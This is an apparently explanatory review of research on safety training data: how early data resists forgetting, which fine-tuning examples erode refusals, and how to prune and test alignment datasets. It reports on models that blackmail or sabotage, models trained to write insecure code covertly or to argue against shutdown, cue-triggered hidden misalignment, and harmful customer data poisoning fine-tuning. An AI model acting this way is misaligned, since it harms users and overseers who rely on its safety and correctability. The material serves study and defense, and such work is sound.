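Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, did keep the amount of data fixed, though not with safety data. They pretrained models with 135 million parameters on about 10 billion tokens of web text, trained them on up to 300 million tokens about music, and then fine-tuned them on text about chemistry. Each model trained on every music text once, and the models differed only in how those texts were split between pretraining and the separate music stage.

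Models that saw more of the music text during pretraining were worse at predicting music text right after the music stage, but better at it after the chemistry stage. Feng and colleagues conclude that the best split lies between the two extremes. That is sensible advice for a developer who cares about performance both before and after later fine-tuning, but retention alone kept improving as more of the music text moved into pretraining.

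In another experiment, the researchers trained every model on music until it stopped improving, whether or not it had seen the music in pretraining. The models were then almost equally good at music, but after they were trained on chemistry, those that had seen the music in pretraining had forgotten less of it. A developer who tested the models right after the music stage would have concluded that the early music was redundant. So a finding that examples are redundant may hold only until the next round of training.

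Feng and colleagues explain the effect with a small linear network that they could analyse mathematically. The network can learn music by using features specific to music or by altering features that music shares with other subjects. Later training on chemistry overwrites the shared features but leaves the music-specific ones unchanged.

The early music matters because of how such a network learns. Each feature's strength is the product of two weights, a × b. The gradient for a is proportional to b, and the gradient for b is proportional to a, so if both are zero, neither can change. Pretraining without music leaves the special features at zero, so the music stage can only alter the shared features. Even a little music in pretraining can move the special features away from zero. The weights in a real language model are never all exactly zero, so the argument suggests only that special features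 would develop slowly there.

The benefit also appeared in most experiments with a one-billion-parameter model. In one, the early data came from Tülu 3, an instruction-tuning collection that includes safety examples. With FLAN, an older instruction dataset, early exposure did not noticeably improve the trade-off between remembering the instructions and learning the new task. All these experiments measured how well models predicted text, and none tested whether a model would still refuse a harmful request.

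In a related analysis, researchers fine-tuned the instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, on chemistry. They measured forgetting as the rise in loss on 50,000 examples from the model's earlier fine-tuning. The model forgot least on examples that its base version could already predict well. Even among examples that the instruction-tuned model predicted equally well, forgetting was about a quarter as large on those the base model had found easy as on those it had found hard. If the same is true of safety data, later training most easily removes what fine-tuning added to the model.

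The best evidence that early data has a lasting effect on dispositions comes from Tice and colleagues, whose models differed only in their pretraining text and still behaved differently after identical fine-tuning. The claim that earlier is always better is less well supported. Feng and colleagues cite Sam and colleagues for it, but in Sam and colleagues' experiments, the models that were safest under ordinary sampling were usually those trained on safety data only after a delay.

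### Suppressing a behaviour and erasing it

A behaviour can disappear from a model's output long before the model loses the ability behind it. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with an artificial language in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*. In their main experiment, the grammar gave every symbol six possible expansions. They trained small transformers on text that used all six, then fine-tuned the models on text that used only three.

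At first, half of the rules in the models' output were missing from the new text. That share soon fell almost to zero, but the models could still interpret the missing rules when a prompt contained them and predict what came next. They lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training.

The two kinds of forgetting have different causes. The fine-tuning data push steadily against producing the missing rules, so the parameters keep moving in the same direction. Nothing in the data pushes against understanding those rules, and that ability erodes only because random variation between batches slowly shifts the parameters. With learning rate η, the distance covered after t steps is roughly:

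steady push: η × t

random drift: η × √t

The number of steps needed to cover a given distance is proportional to 1/η for a steady push and 1/η² for random drift, where η is the learning rate. At a learning rate ten times lower, suppression, which is a steady push, should therefore take ten times as many steps, and erasure, which is random drift, should take a hundred times as many. Runs at three learning rates, the highest ten times the lowest, matched both predictions.

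Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model pretrained on English and French and then fine-tuned only on English. The model stopped writing French well before step 100, but its internal representations of French began to deteriorate only after about step 100. It recovered French immediately if French returned to the training data before that deterioration began, but relearning was much harder afterward. The researchers also fine-tuned two code-writing models to use particular formatting, and saw the pattern only in some cases.

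This suggests that refusal training may leave a model's harmful abilities intact and easy to bring back. By the same reasoning, fine-tuning that makes a model stop refusing may leave its ability to recognise harmful requests intact, in which case a few examples could restore the refusals. The experiments tested neither implication. How long the harmful abilities or the refusals remain recoverable depends on the length and learning rate of the later training.

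### Which later examples erode alignment?

Even harmless fine-tuning can make a model less safe, and some examples do more damage than others. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, measured the size of the gradient that each example in Dolly, a set of 15,000 ordinary instructions, produced in an aligned model. They then fine-tuned the model on different fifths of the data and tested it with harmful requests:

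| Training data | Harmful answers, Qwen 2.5 7B | Harmful answers, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Fifth with the largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |
| Random fifth | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Fifth closest to the median gradient | 5.8% | 4.9% |

Each fifth contained 3,000 examples, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference. Training on the examples with the largest gradients also made the model's predictions more like those of its pretrained version and less like those of the aligned one.

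The examples with large gradients were mostly questions with very short answers, such as classification tasks. An aligned model tends to answer in full sentences, so it gives a one-word answer low probability. In a longer answer, the many predictable tokens would dilute the effect of an unlikely one. The damage may therefore come from an unfamiliar format rather than from anything the examples teach, which would fit the argument behind GRAPE that answers close to a model's own style disturb it less. Rewriting the short answers as full sentences would test this explanation.

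The researchers next fine-tuned models on four datasets in a row: general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. At each step, their method removed examples with an unusually high or low loss, then trained only on the 20% of each batch with gradients closest to the median. Averaged over the four stages, Qwen 2.5 gave harmful answers 10.2% of the time with this method, compared with 36.7% after ordinary fine-tuning and 31.1% with random selection. For Llama, the rates were 18.3%, 44.2% and 31.9%. Capping the size of each gradient step helped Qwen much less (31.2%), so the choice of examples matters, not only the size of each step. The extra gradient calculations increased computation by 51%.

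Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients made Qwen safer still, with a rate of 8.4%, but lowered its average score on the new tasks by 0.8 points. The examples the model had least to learn from also did the least damage to its earlier alignment. A developer who drops them to save money could be left with data that is more harmful to that alignment.

### Good data after bad

Experiments on emergent misalignment can test directly whether finishing training with good data repairs a model. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming tasks in which the assistant always wrote insecure code without saying so. This made the model misaligned on unrelated questions. They then fine-tuned it on up to 10,000 ordinary conversations with a helpful and harmless assistant.

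After all 10,000 examples, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to eight standard questions, such as how to make money quickly, and was about as truthful as the original GPT-4o on a standard test. But when the system prompt required answers inside a Python string, a format that resembles the insecure code data, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned (roughly ten out of 2,400), compared with 0% for GPT-4o without any of this fine-tuning. The researchers call this conditional misalignment. The effect is small, and most of it came from two of the eight questions.

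Much more misalignment remained when the researchers mixed the two kinds of data instead of putting the good data last. With 20% insecure code in the mixture, fewer than 0.4% of answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but the rate rose to 22.3% with the Python format, and to 31.2% for GPT-4.1. The two experiments used different proportions of good and bad data, so the comparison of order isn't exact, but the difference is very large.

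A plausible reason is that a model trained on a mixture has to keep fitting the insecure code until the end, and it can fit both kinds of data by behaving well in conversations and badly in anything that looks like code. When the good data come last, training no longer rewards the bad behaviour. But ordinary conversations contain little code, so training on them may not do much to reduce bad behaviour in contexts that look like code.

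The cue can also be a topic. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

Later training seems to override earlier training mainly in situations that resemble the later data. In the Dispatch experiment, a small number of contrary demonstrations was enough to do this, and they had the same format as the test and dealt with the same kind of decision. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, the later training was about misuse and toxicity while the test was about deception and power-seeking, and the effect of pretraining survived. Ren and Sutherland's formula supports this for a single training step, since training on one prompt has little effect on the answer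 to another if the similarity between the two is low.

This makes a repair hard to verify. Dubiński and colleagues could look for hidden misalignment because they knew what the bad examples looked like. A developer who has noticed bad behaviour but doesn't know which data caused it lacks that information when choosing prompts that might bring the behaviour back.

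## How should an alignment dataset be built and cut down?

Anthropic's attempts to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from using blackmail and sabotage suggest that a developer should improve the answers in a dataset before adding more. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on about 10,000 transcripts that showed the right decision lowered misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%, while training on answers that also gave ethical reasons lowered it to about 3%.

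To get these answers, they added a temporary instruction to the prompt, for example to act openly and within established rules, and deleted that instruction before training. In one resulting transcript, an assistant could alter performance data to beat another system in a comparison. It points out that this would mean falsifying records, objects that the comparison is unfair, and decides to raise the problem through proper channels.

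The number of examples doesn't explain the difference, since some comparisons used exactly 8,000 transcripts per dataset and gave similar results. But using more of the better kind of data, about 85 million tokens instead of 30 million, lowered the rate to about 1%.

### Three million tokens of advice

A much smaller dataset did equally well. In its examples, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. One user, who protects a power grid from hackers, asks whether to let automatic defences affect more than 10% of the network without human approval. The assistant suggests automating small, reversible measures and requiring human approval for anything that could seriously disrupt service, but it declines to name a threshold.

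Three million tokens of such conversations lowered misbehaviour as much as 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test. The resulting model also did better in a broader automated audit, which is stronger evidence of a disposition because the audit covers other kinds of misconduct. The dataset came from a six-step process:

1. Split Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, into sections.
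2. For each section, invent situations in which a user needs help with a difficult problem.
3. Have Claude draft the user's message.
4. Have Claude review the draft and improve it.
5. Generate an answer, using a temporary instruction to follow the constitution.
6. Have Claude compare the conversation with the relevant section of the constitution and rewrite the answer to fit it better.

The full process brought the misbehaviour rate to about 1%. Without step 4 the rate was 2%, a difference within the margin of error, but without step 6, rewriting the answers, it was 19%. Nearly all the benefit therefore depended on step 6.

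This complicates the comparison between 3 million and 85 million tokens. The answers in the test-like scenarios were generated with a temporary instruction but apparently not rewritten. Advice conversations without rewriting did much worse than those scenarios (19% against 3%), so the advice format alone can't explain the reduction in tokens. Rewriting also changes an answer's tone, length and content at once, so the experiment doesn't show that the ethical reasons caused the improvement.

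The evidence is also limited because the main tests covered only three kinds of scenario and most experiments used one or two of Anthropic's models. Kutasov and colleagues warn that other developers may get different results, and that these methods wouldn't prevent a model from learning to cheat in training tasks that reward cheating.

### Do the stated reasons make the difference?

de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested the idea on a much simpler behaviour. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on maths solutions with the final answer in a box, then asked it questions on other subjects. It boxed only 10.3% of those answers. When each training solution began with a sentence stating that the model always boxes its final answer, the rate rose to 94.5%.

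However, a neutral sentence stating that the question came from a larger set of problems raised the rate to 62.5%. Other filler sentences gave rates between 21.5% and 62.5%, and the researchers have no explanation. The stated reason worked best, but irrelevant sentences produced 13% to 62% of its gain, depending on their wording.

They also trained a model to care about animal welfare or to argue against being shut down. In both cases, the behaviour was again stronger when the training answers gave the specific reason for it than when those answers mostly gave ordinary practical reasons.

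It also matters which model writes the reasons. Compared with answers rewritten by the model being trained, answers rewritten by GPT-4.1 strengthened the target behaviour more but also reduced accuracy more on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. In a 32-billion-parameter model, mixing in ordinary questions that the model had answered itself recovered most of the lost accuracy without weakening the behaviour. These questions had to be in the mix from the start, because adding them afterwards restored the accuracy but weakened the behaviour.

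### Safety examples mixed into later training

Developers and their customers often fine-tune an aligned model on an ordinary task, which can weaken its refusals. The usual remedy is to add safety examples to the task data, as Bianchi and colleagues did, and a few hundred can be enough.

Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, compared ways of choosing them. They sorted the examples in Bianchi and colleagues' safety set into refusals of harmful requests, safe answers to harmful requests, refusals of harmless requests and answers to harmless requests. When they added 50 examples of one type at a time to 20,000 general instructions, refusals of harmful requests improved safety the most. They then drew such refusals evenly from all categories of harm. These are the unsafe rates of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on a set of jailbreak prompts:

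| Safety examples added | Random | Refusals, balanced across categories |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 150 | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 6.3% |

Without any safety examples, the rate was about 58%. Balanced selection helped most at around 150 examples, where it did about as well as 200 random ones. Saving about 50 examples is useful if experts write them by hand, but matters little otherwise. Adding more examples also made the model refuse more harmless requests. The Llama 2 model seems to have been a base model, so the table may show how quickly a model learns to refuse rather than how well it retains refusal behavior it has already learned. But balanced selection also helped a Llama 3 model that had already had alignment training.

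The best examples may be those that the model doesn't yet handle safely. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave three aligned models harmful requests, then separated the requests each model refused from those it answered. They paired every request with the same one-sentence refusal, so only the requests differed. Training a model on the requests it had answered made it safer than training it on those it had refused.

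Their selection method turns this into a score. It averages a model's internal activations over 100 refusals and over 100 harmful answers, which gives two reference points. An answer's refusal score is its similarity to the first point minus its similarity to the second. The method then ranks the examples by this difference:

priority = refusal score of the dataset's answer − refusal score of the model's own answer

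For a request about defacing Mount Rushmore, the dataset's refusal scored 0.14 and the model's own answer scored −0.10, so the priority was 0.24. For a request about robbing the Louvre, the dataset's refusal scored 0.15 and the model's own answer scored 0.17. The model already refused this request, so its priority was slightly below zero.

The researchers fine-tuned the models on seven ordinary tasks, adding one safety example for every 100 task examples. The safety examples came from BeaverTails or from Aegis, another public safety dataset. These are the average unsafe rates:

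| Safety examples | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 19.1% | 78.8% |
| BeaverTails, random | 59.2% | 50.1% | 88.3% |
| BeaverTails, chosen by DataRx | 13.7% | 12.3% | 62.4% |
| Aegis, random | 7.5% | 13.8% | 37.8% |
| Aegis, chosen by DataRx | 4.3% | 4.6% | 30.0% |

Adding random examples from BeaverTails made all three models less safe than adding no safety data. Some of its answers are poor examples of refusal, such as one that responds to a question about slipping an insect into someone's food with a story about a friend who likes eating bugs. For Llama and Mistral, switching to random examples from Aegis helped more than choosing the best ones in BeaverTails. Checking the answers in a dataset may therefore help more than ranking its examples.

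### Letting the model write its own safety data

A developer who fine-tunes someone else's model usually can't get its safety training data. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) had the model generate a substitute. The model generates safety-related requests and answers them. A second model flags the unsafe answers, which are then replaced with safe ones. These examples make up 10% of the fine-tuning data, and half of them come from requests the model first answered unsafely, if there are enough.

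After fine-tuning on five ordinary tasks, Llama 3 8B's average unsafe rate was 6.3% without safety data and 0.6% with this mixture. When the researchers deleted the failed answers instead of replacing them, the rate was 5.0%. About three quarters of the improvement therefore came from correcting the model's own failed answers, which a simple quality filter would have deleted.

Adding more safety data did not always make the model safer. When Llama was fine-tuned on school mathematics, raising the share of safety data from 10% to 30% increased the unsafe rate on one set of jailbreaks from 0.9% to 8.1%. The method also lowered Mistral 7B's accuracy on one language test, from 82% without the safety data to 73% with it. Fang and colleagues measured task accuracy and harmful answers but not over-refusal.

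Mixing in safety examples works much less well if the new data is deliberately harmful. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a case where a customer supplied 1,000 examples and the developer added 100 safety examples. The unsafe rate was 3.1% when 5% of the customer's data was harmful, but 37.5% when 25% was. Changing the training method worked better. At each step, the new method removed the part of the gradient from the customer's data that pointed against the gradient from the safety examples. It also trained the model to match the original model's probabilities on the safety examples. With 25% harmful data, this kept the unsafe rate to 4.2%.

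General safety data can also fail to prevent misalignment when every new example is harmless. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, fine-tuned four models on 1,000 conversations that rightly recommended keeping or sharing things like research data. The models then gave similar advice about app users' private data, and the share of these misaligned answers rose from at most 2.4% to between 12% and 31%. Adding up to 4,000 general safety examples didn't reliably lower that share, but adding 50 good answers to privacy questions brought it back to the starting rate. Those 50 questions came from the same generated set as the test questions, so real questions could require more examples.

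### Testing whether examples are redundant

A developer who wants to cut an existing dataset has to find out which parts of it the model can do without. The experiments in the earlier sections suggest a procedure. Take a dataset of 50,000 safety examples as an illustration:

1. Write the tests before cutting anything. They should cover every category of harm in the dataset, harmless requests that look harmful, and situations unlike the training data, such as long tasks in which the model uses tools. Set some tests aside until the end, so that nobody can tune the cuts to them.
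2. Draw random subsets of growing size, say 500, 1,500, 5,000 and 15,000 examples, and train the same starting model on each of them and on the full set. Also test the starting model without any of the data, to see how much safety it already has.
3. Give every run the same number of gradient steps. With two passes and batches of 50, the full set takes 2,000 steps but 5,000 examples take only 200. Since 2,000 steps on the smaller set means 20 passes, which can cause overfitting, run it both ways.
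4. Repeat each run with different random seeds, drawing a new subset each time.
5. Remove whole categories as well as single examples. This shows whether the model can learn the same behaviour from its pretraining and from other categories.
6. Compare any method of choosing examples with random subsets of the same size, trained for the same number of steps.
7. Fine-tune the finished models on a harmless task and test them again, since examples that look redundant at first may slow later forgetting.

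The third step separates the effect of having fewer examples from the effect of training less. If a model trained on 5,000 examples matches one trained on the full set after 2,000 steps but not after 200, it needed more training rather than more examples.

In the fifth step, a developer can replace the answers in a category instead of deleting them. In Google DeepMind's experiments on confusion about dates, replacing answers revealed an effect that deleting them had not.

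### How many test prompts does it take?

Well-aligned models have low unsafe rates, so the differences between them are small and hard to measure. If one model has a true unsafe rate of 2% and another 3%, the number of test prompts needed for each is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0291) / 0.0001 ≈ 3,800

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so two equally safe models will seem to differ in one comparison out of 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test will detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. With only 1,000 prompts per model, it would do so about 30% of the time. Many studies that report a small subset to be "as safe as" the full dataset could therefore have missed a 50% increase in unsafe answers. Telling 2% from 2.5% would take about 13,800 prompts.

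The formula assumes that the prompts are independent. Asking 380 questions ten times each gives 3,800 answers but much less information than asking 3,800 different questions. Using the same prompts for both models can reduce the number needed, because the developer can look only at the prompts where the models' results differ.

Even with 3,800 prompts, a developer is comparing only two particular models. Comparing two datasets also requires repeated training runs, because models trained on the same dataset vary by chance. If the unsafe rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, detecting a one-point difference between datasets takes about six runs on each.

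### Protecting rare categories

A random subset can lose a small category altogether. If a dataset has ten examples of an AI agent admitting a mistake, each has a 90% chance of being left out of a random tenth. The probability that all ten are left out is:

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

With 20 such categories, the developer should expect to lose about seven. To bring the risk of losing any one category below 5%, the random subset would have to contain at least 26% of the dataset. Keeping every example in the small categories and cutting randomly only in the large ones would require far fewer examples. It would also protect rare examples, each of which may be the model's only source for its kind of case if Feldman's argument is right. The coverage-based selection that Less is Safer uses could help where nobody has labelled the categories.

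Small categories also need their own tests, each with enough prompts. If a model passes ten independent prompts about admitting mistakes, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level.

Cutting a large category also reduces its weight in training. If refusals make up 10% of the data and the developer deletes nine tenths of them, their share falls to about 1%. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) uses separate settings for what share of the candidate examples to keep and how strongly the safety data influences training. The method keeps a set of examples checked by clinicians, whatever their scores. A developer could protect rare safety examples in the same way.

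### Other models and other tests

A dataset cut down for one model may not suit another. In Fang and colleagues' experiments, adding Aegis examples made Llama, Qwen and Mistral safer but raised OLMo 2's unsafe rate from 0.95% to 2.5%. OLMo 2 was already very safe, so the examples could help it little, and imperfect answers could do more harm. DataRx looks for requests that a particular model fails to refuse, and a stronger model may fail on different ones. Balancing categories is probably easier to reuse, and it lowered harm scores in all four other models Pham and colleagues tested it on.

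The right safety examples can also depend on the task. *Two to Tango* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that different fine-tuning tasks put different parts of a model's safety training at risk. Its method therefore chooses safety and task examples together, and updates the choice of safety examples during training. A company that fine-tunes one model for medical advice and another for writing code might need to draw a different safety set for each from the same larger collection, which is a reason to keep the discarded examples.

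Using a benchmark to decide which examples to cut is riskier still. After training on the conversations about research data, the four models in Bakman and colleagues' study gave misaligned answers to fewer than 1% of the questions in two general tests, and their results on a third test hardly changed. If the 50 privacy examples had been part of a larger safety dataset, a developer relying on those tests would have judged them redundant and deleted them, even though they kept the models from giving bad advice about private data.

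The same can happen to examples that distinguish between two motives, if both motives lead to the same right answer on every test question. It can also happen to harmless examples that resemble harmful ones, if the tests count only unsafe answers.
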